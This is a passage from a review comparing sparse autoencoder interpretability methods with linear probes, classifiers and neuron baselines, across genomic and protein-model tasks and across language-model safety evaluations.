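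Neither method marks out a prophage directly. The team moved a window along each genome and used the classifier to score every position. A prophage should appear as a long run of high scores, so the team rescaled the scores within each genome, smoothed them, kept those above a threshold, merged regions separated by small gaps and dropped short regions. It processed the latent's activity with the same algorithm.

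The latent's average Matthews correlation was 0.636 and the classifier's was 0.680. Both scored lower than geNomad (0.794), which combines a search for known viral genes with a neural network, and PHASTER (0.786), which relies on similarity to known phages. The latent did better than two other dedicated tools, PhiSpy (0.585) and VirSorter2 (0.387).

The classifier could weigh every entry of the activation and was trained on thousands of labelled fragments, yet it beat the latent by only 0.044. The latent is a single number, and the SAE found its direction without labels. In the harmful-intent test, by contrast, the best single latent did much worse than the linear probe. The small gap here suggests that Evo 2 represents something close to "viral DNA" along one direction, and that the SAE recovered most of it.

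The latent did benefit from labels in other ways. The Evo 2 researchers had chosen it because it fired on known prophages. The LAMBDA team also tuned the smoothing and thresholds separately for each method, apparently on the same genomes it used for scoring. This processing matters a great deal, since the classifier scored only 0.439 without it.

The classifier also had to work on DNA unlike its training data. It was trained on fragments that were clearly viral or clearly bacterial, but whole genomes contain decayed prophages and other mobile DNA that looks partly viral. Its false-positive rate was 4.4% on fragments and 12.5% on whole genomes before processing. The DeepMind team had hoped SAEs would have an advantage on unfamiliar data, but the SAE narrowly lost here too.

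The latent fired cleanly on the prophages of some genomes, but in others it was noisy or fired mainly outside the prophages. LAMBDA suggests that Evo 2 may have been trained on too little DNA from some groups of bacteria, or that it spreads the prophage signal over several components. A lack of training data should also hurt the classifier, because it depends on the same model. A probe on 10 or 20 latents would test whether the signal is spread out, and would also be closer to the SAE probes that researchers have tried on language models.

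*LAMBDA* reports no result for the best single neuron or principal component either, so it doesn't show that an SAE is needed to find such a direction. Part of the phage signal seems to be quite simple. When the team gave Evo 2 random weights, a linear probe on its activations still separated phage fragments from bacterial ones with a correlation of 0.618, compared with 0.951 for the trained model. ProkBERT-mini, a DNA model with about one-sixtieth as many parameters as Evo 2, scored 0.658 at finding prophages, slightly better than the latent.

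### When the methods see different data

*A systematic assessment of machine learning for structural variant filtering* (Kalra, Paulin and Sedlazeck, 2026) reports a much worse result for SAEs. A structural variant is a large difference between a person's genome and a reference genome, here an insertion or deletion of at least 50 DNA letters. Software detects these variants from sequencing reads, the overlapping pieces of DNA that a sequencing machine outputs, and some of its detections, known as calls, are false. The task is to remove the false calls and keep the real ones. The dataset had 50,795 calls, of which 5,953 were false.

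| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Image-recognition network on pictures of the aligned reads | 95.9% |
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) on 15 features | 95.7% |
| Logistic regression on the same 15 features | 94.4% |
| No filter | 93.8% |
| Neural network on SAE latents | 92.4% |
| Rule that counts latents associated with false calls | 91.1% |

Both SAE filters had a lower F1 score than using no filter. The unfiltered score is high because most calls are real. The test set had 8,968 true calls and 1,191 false ones, so accepting every call gives 100% recall and 88.3% precision, and F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 93.8%. The random forest gained only two percentage points over this, although it removed 47% of the false calls and lost only 1.6% of the true ones. The SAE scores come from a subset that uses one version of the reference genome. Accepting every call in that subset would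 give an F1 of about 93.5%, still higher than either SAE filter.

However, the forest's features included evidence that Evo 2 never received, such as how many reads supported a call and how densely reads covered the region. Evo 2 received only the reference DNA around the call, which is the same for everyone. If one person really has a deletion at some position and the software wrongly reports the same deletion in another person, the latents would be identical in both cases, and no classifier using them could tell the cases apart. At best, Evo 2's activations could show which kinds of sequence tend to cause errors.

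The benchmark doesn't include a linear probe on raw Evo 2 activations, a baseline that would have had the same handicap. The SAE was also unusual because it had only as many latents as the activations had dimensions (4,096), and Kalra and colleagues trained it on the DNA around only about 40,000 variants.

One of the SAE's latents did learn something recognisable: it specialised in deletions of Alu elements, sequences of about 300 letters that recur throughout the human genome. Of the deletions it fired on, 98.7% overlapped a known Alu element. Another latent fired only on false calls. Kalra and colleagues see SAEs' future role here as suggesting features that simpler classifiers could then use. That would add little for Alu elements, because the program they used to check the latent already finds these elements.

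*Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* has a similar gap. It sorts microbial enzymes into 161 classes according to the reactions they speed up. A logistic regression given only which 64 latents were most active in each protein chose the right class for 78.9% of the test proteins, and for 85.6% when it was also given the strength of those latents. BLASTp, the protein version of the BLAST search program, reached 80.5% by copying the class of the most similar training protein, and a logistic regression on three-letter pieces of the sequence reached 57.3%.

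BLASTp found no related protein for 123 of the 974 test proteins, and the study counted all 123 as errors when scoring it. Where it did find a relative, it was right about 92% of the time. A biologist could therefore use BLASTp whenever it returns an answer and need a model only for the rest. For 62% of those 123 proteins, the SAE probe's top five guesses included the correct class, which could be useful. But a linear probe on ESMC's raw activations could also make guesses for these proteins, and the main comparison doesn't include one. The logistic regression was trained on 3,894 labelled enzymes, although the paper describes its method as needing no task-specific training.

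### The same activations with and without an SAE

Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, made the comparison that these studies lack. They trained SAEs on several layers of the 650-million-parameter ESM-2, then fitted linear probes to the latents and to the raw activations, using the same labels. The probes had to predict four things:

- the local shape of the protein chain at each amino acid (helix, strand or other)
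- where in the cell a protein ends up
- thermostability, measured as a protein's melting temperature
- whether hamster cells, which drug companies use as protein factories, can produce a given human protein

For three of the tasks, the researchers avoided putting similar proteins in both the training and test sets, using a limit of 25% or 40% identical sequence. For cell location, they used an existing split with a comparable safeguard. These splits make the tests harder than random splits would, because a probe can't succeed just by recognising close relatives of the proteins it was trained on.

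The two kinds of probe performed similarly at predicting a protein's location in the cell, its thermostability and its production in hamster cells. In most layers, the SAE probe was better at predicting the shape of the chain, which Adams and colleagues attribute to the many latents that track helices and strands. They plot the scores for each layer but don't list them, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge. Like most SAE probes on proteins, theirs could use every latent, whereas those in the harmful-intent test could use at most 50. Without that limit, one would expect probes on a good SAE to roughly match the other kind.

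Adams and colleagues had hoped that people could interpret the probe. For proteins in the cell nucleus, its largest weights fell on latents for nuclear localisation signals, short stretches that direct a protein there. One of these latents activates on a two-part signal, even though the length of the piece between the parts varies. The thermostability probe was less impressive because in the middle layers it relied mostly on latents for single amino acids, so it largely measured a protein's composition. A baseline that counts amino acids would have shown how much ESM-2 contributes to this task, much as counting words did in AxBench.

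Other weights revealed shortcuts. In an early layer, the top latent for disordered regions fired on the start of the chain, where many proteins happen to be disordered. This would have been harder to notice after training only on raw activations. As with the question-mark latent, the SAE made a weakness visible without improving the score.

*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* also compares an SAE probe with a linear probe. Both were trained to predict melting temperature from 522 labelled nanobodies and tested on 147 others. With the original ESM-2, the rank correlation between predicted and measured temperatures was 0.739 for the SAE probe and 0.695 for the linear probe. After ESM-2 was fine-tuned on melting temperatures, the correlations were 0.787 for the SAE probe and 0.780 for the linear probe.

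The test set is too small to show whether these differences are real. The 95% confidence interval for predictions from the fine-tuned model's raw activations runs from 0.689 to 0.849, which includes all four scores. If the larger gain with the original ESM-2 is real, it may come from extra data. The SAE was trained on 100,000 unlabelled nanobody sequences, whereas the original ESM-2 had only been trained on proteins in general. That would still be a practical advantage, since unlabelled sequences are easy to obtain, but fine-tuning ESM-2 on the same sequences might help as much.

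The nanobody researchers also checked nine mutations with a physics simulation that estimates how each one changes a protein's stability. For eight of them, the simulation and the SAE probe predicted the same direction of change. This supports the SAE probe's predictions, but the linear probe would presumably have got most of the same mutations right, because the two probes on the fine-tuned model made predictions with a correlation of 0.993 on the test set. The SAE's contribution was in identifying which positions to look at.

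Hou and colleagues ran a test closer to DeepMind's probes on reconstructions. They replaced ESM-2's last-layer activations with MotifAE's reconstructions and used ESM-2 to predict the effects of mutations in the usual way. On their stability data, the median rank correlation was 0.44 with the reconstructed activations and 0.43 with the originals. The two also performed about equally well on other laboratory measurements and on mutations found in patients. Unlike DeepMind's SAEs, this one seems to have discarded little that mattered for the task. But Hou and colleagues had chosen the dictionary size partly by how well the reconstructions predicted the effects of mutations, so the test somewhat favoured the SAE.

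*Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* reports no baseline. An obvious one would be the probability that ESM-2 itself assigns to the mutated amino acid, which biologists already use to predict the effects of mutations.

### Learning from 8 to 384 labels

Measuring a protein's function in the laboratory is slow and expensive, so protein engineers often have only a few dozen labelled examples. *Sparse Autoencoders for Low-N Protein Function Prediction and Design* (Tsui, Talreja and Aghazadeh, 2025) tested whether SAEs help with so few examples. It used six datasets from deep mutational scans of five proteins, which measure properties such as a fluorescent protein's brightness.

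The researchers trained probes on 8, 24, 96 or 384 labelled variants and tested how well they ranked variants not used in training. They split the data in five ways. The easiest split was random. In harder splits, the test variants had mutations at positions that never changed in the training data, or had more mutations than the training variants. In the hardest, the probes were trained only on variants that worked worse than the natural protein and tested on those that worked better. Six datasets, four label counts and five splits gave 120 comparisons.

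Tsui and colleagues report that SAE probes beat their ESM-2 baselines in 58% of cases. One baseline used the scores ESM-2 gives to each possible amino acid. The other, which is the relevant one here, was a linear probe on the raw activations. By the published averages, the SAE probe did better than this linear probe in 76 of the 120 comparisons, worse in 31 and the same in 13. It never did worse on the fluorescent protein. These are the best results for SAE probes in any of the biological comparisons. Kantamneni and colleagues, by contrast, found that SAE probes gave no meaningful gain on language tasks with few labels.

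The gains were small, about 0.02 in rank correlation on average. Each published score is the mean of nine runs, which varied a lot. With 24 labels and a random split, for example, the SAE probe scored 0.38 ± 0.12 (mean ± standard deviation) on the fluorescent protein and the linear probe scored 0.26 ± 0.10. On the human protein DLG4, they scored 0.60 ± 0.05 and 0.58 ± 0.05. Some of this variation comes from the choice of training examples, which may affect both probes alike, so the difference between the probes could vary less than their scores do. Tsui and colleagues don't report how much the difference varied. The 120 comparisons also share proteins and test data, so they provide much less evidence than 120 independent tests would.

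The lowest scores are especially hard to interpret because the tables give the absolute value of each correlation. A probe that ranked variants slightly worse than chance would look the same as one that ranked them slightly better. The comparison therefore means little on the hardest split, where most scores are below 0.2 and the SAE probe lost more often than it won.

The SAE probe used all 4,096 latents, about three times as many inputs as the linear probe, so its advantage can't come from having fewer weights to fit. Both probes used ridge regression, which discourages large weights. Tsui and colleagues suggest that the SAE concentrates the useful signal in a small share of its latents. The largest 5% of the weights accounted for about 38% of the variance in the SAE probe and 28% in the linear probe. This fits their explanation, but the difference is not dramatic.

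In the published averages, the SAE's advantage is between 0.02 and 0.03 at every label count from 8 to 384. If the SAE mainly made up for scarce labels, this advantage should shrink as labels become more plentiful. The SAE may instead help because its encoder is nonlinear. The encoder sets most latents to zero, so a linear probe on latents can fit patterns that a linear probe on activations can't. In that case, an untrained encoder of the same size might also help, which would be easy to test.

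For each dataset, the researchers fine-tuned ESM-2 on evolutionary relatives of the protein, then trained a separate SAE on the same sequences. This is legitimate because it uses no measurements of function, and it is practical for someone working on one protein. But the result may not carry over to general SAEs such as those of Adams and colleagues. It is also unclear from the paper whether the baseline probes used the fine-tuned ESM-2 or the original. If they used the original, part of the gain would be due to fine-tuning.

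### Designing proteins by steering

Tsui and colleagues also used their SAEs to design new variants. They took the latents with the largest weights in a probe trained on 24 labels, raised or lowered one of them, decoded the result and ran it through the rest of ESM-2 to get a new sequence. They repeated this with different strengths and kept the 50 designs with the highest probe scores. For comparison, they searched for sequences that scored highly on the two baseline probes and made 50 random variants.

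SAE steering produced the best design in five of the six datasets and tied for best in the sixth. For five datasets, however, the designs' scores were predictions from a neural network trained on the laboratory data, not measurements. Some of these datasets contain only single and double mutations, but a design could have up to five, so the network had to extrapolate.

The sixth dataset, from an earlier study by Wu and colleagues, is more reliable. It covers combinations of mutations at four positions in a protein that binds antibodies, and has a measured value for every design.

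| Method | Best of 50 | Average of the top five | Average of all 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE steering | 3.89 | 2.70 | 0.67 |
| Random mutation | 3.61 | 2.27 | 0.33 |
| Search with the probe on raw activations | 1.69 | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| Search with the probe on amino-acid scores | 1.69 | 1.13 | 0.15 |

The best design from SAE steering beat the best from random mutation by only 0.28, and random mutation did much better than both searches. The best of 50 designs depends heavily on luck, so that lead could easily disappear in another batch. The averages are more favourable to SAE steering, but the difference of 0.34 is only moderate evidence because scores varied widely across the 50 designs, with standard deviations of 0.94 for steering and 0.76 for random mutation.

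The searches probably did poorly more because the probes were weak than because they used raw activations. With 24 labels, no probe on this dataset had an average rank correlation above 0.17 on the random split. A search guided by such a probe will tend to find sequences that the probe scores too highly. The SAE probe was no better, at 0.15, so steering is unlikely to have succeeded because the probe identified the right changes. The amino acids in the steered designs came from ESM-2's own output layers, which tend to produce substitutions that are common in related proteins. That tendency alone could have kept steering away from the worst variants.

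Tsui and colleagues changed both the representation and the search procedure, so we can't tell from their results how much each change contributed. A fairer test would steer ESM-2 along the linear probe's direction in the raw activations and keep everything else the same, as AxBench did for language models.

*Sparse Autoencoders in Protein Engineering Campaigns* (2025) also reports that steering with latents improved the predicted activity of enzyme variants. The researchers picked candidate latents, checked by intervention that they affected the output, and then fixed their values or removed them while a protein model generated sequences. As in most of Tsui's experiments, the improvement was not measured in a laboratory.

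### The comparisons side by side

| Task and measure | SAE | Baseline | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prophages, Matthews correlation | 0.636 (one latent) | 0.680 (classifier on raw activations), 0.794 (geNomad) | Reasonable for the classifier, though it trained on fragments; geNomad also uses known viral genes |
| Structural variants, F1 | 92.4% | 95.7% (random forest), 93.8% (no filter) | Poor: only the forest had evidence from reads |
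| Enzyme class, accuracy | 78.9% to 85.6% | 80.5% (BLASTp) | Incomplete: no probe on raw activations |
| Cell location, thermostability and production in hamster cells | Similar | Similar (linear probe) | Good: same model and labels |
| Shape of the protein chain, accuracy | Higher in most layers | Lower in most layers (linear probe) | Good: same model and labels |
| Nanobody melting temperature, rank correlation, original ESM-2 | 0.739 | 0.695 (linear probe) | Fairly good, but the SAE had extra unlabelled data and the test set was small |
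| The same, fine-tuned ESM-2 | 0.787 | 0.780 (linear probe) | Good, but the test set was small |
| Protein function with 8 to 384 labels | Ahead in 76 of 120 comparisons | Ahead in 31 (linear probe) | Fairly good: same labels, but a separate SAE for each dataset and large error bars |
| Designed variants, best measured value | 3.89 | 3.61 (random mutation), 1.69 (search with a linear probe) | Weak: one dataset, and the search procedures differed |
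| Stability of protein domains, rank correlation | 0.61 | 0.43 (ESM-2 alone) | Poor: only the SAE method used stability labels |
| Loss of function | Latents track it | None | No comparison |

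## Are the two fields judging success by the same standard?

The two fields mostly use different standards. Biologists usually ask whether an SAE's latents match known concepts better than single neurons do, while safety researchers ask whether the SAE beats the best available method. Similar scores can therefore count as a success in one field and a failure in the other.

Hou and colleagues presented MotifAE's median AUROC of 0.88 as a success because a standard SAE reached only 0.80. In AxBench, latents chosen with labels scored 0.917, but this counted against SAEs because a linear probe did better and a simple word count did nearly as well. Locating a motif within a protein may well be harder than spotting a concept in a text, so 0.88 could be the more impressive result, but this is hard to judge without a linear probe trained on the same motif labels.

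A single latent can also pass one field's test and fail the other's. Evo 2's prophage latent fires on known prophages, so the SAE has recovered a concept by the usual biological standard. The latent fails the safety standard because the older program geNomad and a classifier on Evo 2's raw activations both find prophages more accurately.

Comparing latents with neurons is a reasonable way to study what a model has learned, but someone choosing a tool needs to know how well the alternatives work. Language-model researchers compared latents with simpler units before biologists did. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that SAE latents were consistently more interpretable than the baselines, which were other directions in the same activations. Simon and Zou made a similar comparison for proteins in 2024, and most of the stricter tests on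 language models appeared in 2025. Part of the difference between the fields may be that biologists adopted SAEs before language-model researchers adopted stricter tests.

### How good can a worthless latent look?

Choosing the best latent from a long list makes SAEs look better than they are. Suppose an SAE has 12,288 latents, and none of them has anything to do with whether a protein is an enzyme. Someone scores every latent on 275 proteins, of which 138 are enzymes and 137 are not. The AUROC of a worthless latent is 0.5 on average, but luck moves it up or down. With m positive and n negative examples and no tied values, its standard deviation is

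√[(m + n + 1) / (12mn)] = √[276 / (12 × 138 × 137)] ≈ 0.035

If the latents are independent, about 25 of them will score above 0.60, and the best will reach about 0.64. Anyone who reports only the best latent will seem to have found one that weakly detects enzymes. The best of 320 uninformative neurons would reach only about 0.60, so the SAE would score higher even though its latents are uninformative too.

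The simplest protection is to test the latent on held-out data, meaning examples that weren't used to choose it. A latent that scored well by luck will score about 0.5 on new proteins. There is about a 5% chance that at least one of the 25 will score above 0.60 again. Simon and Zou's matching method includes this kind of check.

Researchers who want a whole list of matches can also correct for false discoveries. For each latent, they compute a p-value, the probability that a worthless latent would score at least as high. Accepting every p-value below 0.05 would let in about 614 of the 12,288 worthless latents. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

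p ≤ 0.05 × rank / 12,288

The procedure accepts that latent and all those ranked above it. If 100 latents scored above 0.617, for example, luck would explain only about five of them, and the procedure would accept all 100. If just one latent stood out, it would need a score of about 0.66 to be accepted.

Both protections can fail if the proteins are related. In an extreme case, if the 275 proteins belonged to 50 families of nearly identical members, the effective sample would be 50, and the best worthless latent could reach about 0.8 by chance. A random split would put members of the same family in both halves, so that score would carry over to the held-out data. The split has to keep related proteins in the same half, as Adams and colleagues tried to do by limiting sequence similarity.

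### SAEs with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs find the correct directions in artificial data, where those directions are known. They created 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time. To imitate the mix of common and rare concepts in real data, they made some directions active in about 6% of inputs and others in only about three in a million. They then trained four kinds of SAE, giving each the correct dictionary size and number of active latents.

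All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variation in the activations, which would normally be considered decent reconstruction. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while BatchTopK, a variant that applies the limit on active latents to a whole batch of inputs, recovered three of 3,200. The task was therefore solvable, but an SAE could reconstruct the activations well without solving it.

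Kendiukhov and the enzyme study used TopK, while the Gemma Scope SAEs use JumpReLU, one of the designs that did badly on the artificial data. This difference in design might give some biological studies an advantage. The argument is weak, though, because concepts in the artificial data occur independently, and Kantamneni and colleagues found little difference between SAE designs when they tested probes on a real model.

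Nobody knows the true directions in a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with ones that had random parts. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B and SAEs of 73,728 latents, and used three baselines:

- a frozen decoder, where the dictionary directions are random and never change
- a frozen encoder, where random weights determine what each latent responds to, and only its threshold and the decoder can learn
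- a soft-frozen decoder, where each dictionary direction starts out random and has to stay close to where it started

The paper's main comparison is between ordinary SAEs and the best of these baselines. The baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the SAEs, 0.69 for probing, compared with 0.72, and 0.73 for causal editing, compared with 0.72. Causal editing means changing one fact in the model's output without disturbing others.

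These numbers make SAEs look closer to random than they are. The soft-frozen decoder, the baseline that did best on most measures, could turn its directions by up to 37 degrees. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to a right angle. A 37-degree turn can raise a direction's cosine similarity with a chosen concept from about 0 to 0.6, so this baseline can learn a great deal. The fully frozen versions were clearly worse at reconstruction, explaining about 60% of the variation compared with 85% for an ordinary SAE. They were also worse at causal editing, scoring about 0.6 compared with 0.72 to 0.74.

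The probing result is harder to dismiss, and its method is the closest to how biologists match latents to concepts. Korznikov and colleagues used labels to pick the single latent that best separated two classes of text. In one comparison, the ordinary SAE and the frozen decoder both had an accuracy of 0.70, and the frozen encoder had 0.65. Guessing gives 0.50, so the SAE with random encoder weights achieved three-quarters of the ordinary SAE's improvement over guessing. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that a large enough dictionary will contain some latents that correlate with a concept by chance. They see this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

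The same baseline would be useful for proteins. Training an SAE on ESM-2 with a frozen random encoder would show how many of Simon and Zou's 143 concepts the SAE can match without learning what its latents should respond to.

### SAEs on random networks

Another control trains the SAE as usual, but on a network whose weights have been randomised. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this control to models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models. For each of 100 latents per SAE, a language model wrote a description based on example texts, then used it to judge whether the latent fired on marked words.

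For the largest model in the study, these scores were about as high with random weights as with trained ones. The gap was wider for small models. Scores fell nearly to chance only when the researchers replaced each word's input with fresh noise every time the word appeared.

The latents themselves did differ between random and trained models. With random weights, they tended to fire on only one or a few word fragments, in both early and late layers. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of fragments, as expected if they tracked more abstract concepts. The latents in random models may be so narrow because individual words are already rare and distinct in the input, and a random network passes this structure along. A latent that fires only on the word "river" is easy to describe and predict, but it shows nothing about what the model has learned.

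Simon and Zou found a similar pattern in a shuffled version of ESM-2, where no latents matched a Swiss-Prot concept but hundreds were strongly associated with single amino acids, the protein equivalent of single words. Matching latents to annotations therefore distinguished the trained model from the shuffled one, while automatic descriptions had failed to distinguish trained language models from random ones. This is probably because recognising a binding site or a domain requires information from the surrounding sequence. Heap and colleagues cite a similar result for chess, where SAEs found much more structure in trained models than in random ones.

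This supports the biological standard. It also suggests giving Simon and Zou's Swiss-Prot matches more weight than their Claude-written descriptions, whose scores resemble those that were misleading in Pythia. But the control shows only that ESM-2 learned the concepts in training, which a linear probe could also show. In *LAMBDA*, a linear probe for phage DNA scored far higher on the trained Evo 2 than on a version with random weights.

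### Latents that miss what they seem to detect

A latent can fire only on examples of one concept and still miss many other examples of it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often this happens. They collected 15 snippets of text on which a latent fired, had GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar ones, and defined the latent's sensitivity as the share of the new snippets on which it also fired.

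Most latents in a million-latent Gemma Scope SAE did well. But of 1,347 latents with near-perfect interpretability scores, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. The new texts did not cause these failures, because human judges who did not know where each text came from rated 79% of the texts that had failed to trigger a latent as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of texts on which the latent had fired.

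About 6% of the highly interpretable latents were unreliable. The true share could be higher, because Tian and colleagues had to leave out most of the latents they sampled, including rare ones and ones that stopped firing when the text was shortened. They also found that average sensitivity fell as SAEs grew larger, which is consistent with absorption getting worse.

Missed cases matter more under the safety standard. A latent for harmful requests is a poor filter if it misses half of them, however clear its examples look. Biologists who use F1 count misses, so their standard is stricter on this point than one based on automatic descriptions, although counting recall by domain makes it more lenient.

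Results can also depend on the training run. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compares pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. For Llama 3 8B, the two SAEs shared 30% of their latents. Many of the unshared latents were also interpretable, so each SAE lacked interpretable latents that the other had. A list of the biological concepts in one SAE is therefore a sample of what a model represents, and a new hypothesis based on a latent is more convincing if several runs produce that latent.

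### Are neurons a fair comparison?

Biologists' main baseline, the model's neurons, may be weaker than it sounds because "neuron" can mean two things. Interpretability researchers usually mean the hidden units of an MLP, a block inside each layer of a language model or protein model. The MLP adds its output to the residual stream, a running total that passes from layer to layer. Simon and Zou instead use "neurons" to mean the 320 entries of ESM-2's residual stream after each layer.

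Little in training pushes concepts to line up with single entries of the residual stream. The 2023 paper on interpretable features found that, in language models, these entries are no easier to interpret than random directions. If that also holds for ESM-2, a sparse autoencoder that beats its neurons has done little more than beat random directions.

MLP neurons are a stronger baseline. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that MLP neurons describe a language model's computations about as sparsely as SAE latents do.

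Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) went further and argued that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata thinks a famous neuron in an image model, which responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, detects V shapes. Many had taken it as proof that networks pack unrelated concepts together. A preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Roughly 90% of these had one main function, 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained.

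Cammarata acknowledges that these figures depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the audit includes. The 90% figure is also not comparable with Cammarata's 1.7% from 2023, as thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything*. A fairer comparison uses the same model, GPT-2 XL. Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

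A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), supports a more careful version of the claim. It found that most neurons in another Qwen model have a single role or one that matters far more than the rest, though some combine unrelated roles. Given a short description of a neuron, a language model could distinguish passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy. That is a fairly easy test, and Korznikov's soft-frozen SAEs did well on a similar one.

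In November, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) made a narrower claim in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. A neuron can still contribute different concepts at different times. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking program John the Ripper.

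IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Nanda thinks that Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of the examples still appear to mix concepts. Nanda also worries that understanding part of what a neuron does will not guarantee a complete picture, since neurons can have other effects in combination.

These findings come from language and image models, so they do not show that MLP neurons in ESM-2 or Evo 2 are equally clear. Cammarata found that neurons in smaller image models cover broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. The ESM-2 that Simon and Zou studied has only 8 million parameters, so its MLP neurons might be too broad to match specific Swiss-Prot entries. Someone could test this by scoring them against Swiss-Prot in the same way as the latents. Until someone does, the result of 143 concepts for the SAE and 15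 for neurons shows only that the SAE beat one kind of neuron, probably the easier kind to beat.

MLP neurons, much like SAEs, can meet one of the two standards without meeting the other. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by their descriptions, example texts and effects on the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Units found without labels can therefore be informative even when a classifier trained with labels outperforms them.

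### Unpublished results

There is little evidence that the two literatures also diverge because biologists mostly publish successes and safety researchers mostly publish failures. Korznikov and colleagues cite ten works from 2025 that report problems with SAEs, so negative results on language models are clearly being published. By September 2026, the disappointment was so familiar that Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* told general readers that attempts to put such methods to practical use had generally failed to beat simpler ones.

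Biology has also produced unfavourable results, including Kendiukhov's on gene regulation and those of Kalra and colleagues on structural variants. These don't show how many results in either field went unpublished. But several published biology papers never compare the SAE with a linear probe on the same activations, so they could not have produced the kind of negative result that is common in safety research.

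### Judging a hypothesis generator

Biologists can reasonably reply that an SAE meant to suggest hypotheses should be judged by how many of its suggestions survive testing, not by whether it beats the best detector. Suppose a latent flags 100 possible binding sites and only five are real. A laboratory might be delighted with five new binding sites if each test was cheap, whereas a filter for harmful requests would be useless if 95% of the requests it flagged were harmless.

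A discovery can even lower a latent's score against known labels, as happened with Simon and Zou's Nudix latent, though any method that found the same site would have lost marks in the same way. On this view, matches to known concepts are a preliminary check that the latents track real biology, and the more important results come afterwards.

The argument is sound, but the biological studies have not yet met the standard it sets, because their specific hypotheses still await laboratory confirmation.

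A success rate would also need a baseline. BLAST also suggests functions for unlabelled proteins, and a linear probe or a set of MLP neurons could too. AuditBench compared tools for safety audits in this way. A laboratory could similarly test equal numbers of suggested functions from an SAE and from BLAST, without telling the experimenters which were which, and count how many of each were right.

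## Does the gap come from the kind of task?

The kind of task explains part of the gap. SAE probes seldom beat linear probes when researchers have labels for the concept they want to detect, but SAEs have produced useful leads when researchers didn't know what to look for. This explanation doesn't fit all the results, though. SAE probes roughly tie with linear probes on proteins, and SAEs gave little benefit in AuditBench, a discovery task.

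### Concepts as inputs and concepts as outputs

In *Position*, Peng and colleagues sort tasks by whether the concept is an input, as in detection, steering and unlearning, or an output, as in discovery. A concept can be "unknown" in this sense even if it is familiar. For example, a researcher knows what surprise is but may not know that headlines mentioning it get more clicks.

The paper places the negative results on probing, steering and unlearning on the known side. Its main examples on the unknown side are HypotheSAEs, a method for finding what predicts an outcome, and a 2025 study by Lindsey and colleagues of how a language model produces its answers, which used a close relative of SAEs. In one of that study's cases, the model had to write a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the end of the first line, latents for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were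 already active, and the second line ended in "rabbit". The model had apparently planned its rhyme, and interventions supported this. A linear probe for "rabbit" might have revealed the same thing, but only if someone had already thought to look for that word.

Peng and colleagues also point out that discoveries are easy to check. Once researchers have found a concept through a latent, they can label their data for that concept directly and ignore the latent. The new labels will cover the relevant texts even if the latent missed half of them. In detection, the latent's misses go uncorrected, so each one is an error.

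A survey like this can't settle whether the gap comes from the kind of task, because the successes and failures also differ in their models, baselines and measures. The paper doesn't rule out using SAEs for known concepts. A better test is to compare SAEs with other methods on discovery tasks.

### HypotheSAEs and its rivals

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, ran such a comparison. It isn't independent evidence, since Movva and Peng also led the position paper. HypotheSAEs starts from texts with a known outcome, such as headlines and their click rates, and works in three steps:

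1. Convert each text into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents the whole text, and train a TopK SAE on the embeddings.
2. Predict the outcome from the latents, using a regression whose penalty leaves only 20 latents with nonzero weights.
3. Show GPT-4o ten texts on which a chosen latent fires strongly and ten on which it fires weakly, and ask what distinguishes them. Do this three times and keep the description that best matches the latent.

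GPT-4o-mini then marks which held-out texts fit each description, and a new regression tests whether those marks, made without the SAE, predict the outcome.

Movva and colleagues also work out how much a poor description can cost. Let S be the difference in average outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, between texts with and without some property. Then

S(description) ≥ S(latent) − (1 − m) / q

Here m is the description's precision or recall in predicting where the latent fires, whichever is lower. q is the share of texts that don't fit the description or the share on which the latent doesn't fire, whichever is smaller. If m and q are both 0.9, the loss is at most 0.11, so if a latent has a difference of 0.30, its description has a difference of at least 0.19. But the differences for the successful headline descriptions were only 0.09 to 0.26. The formula often guarantees little for differences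 this small, so the held-out check is essential.

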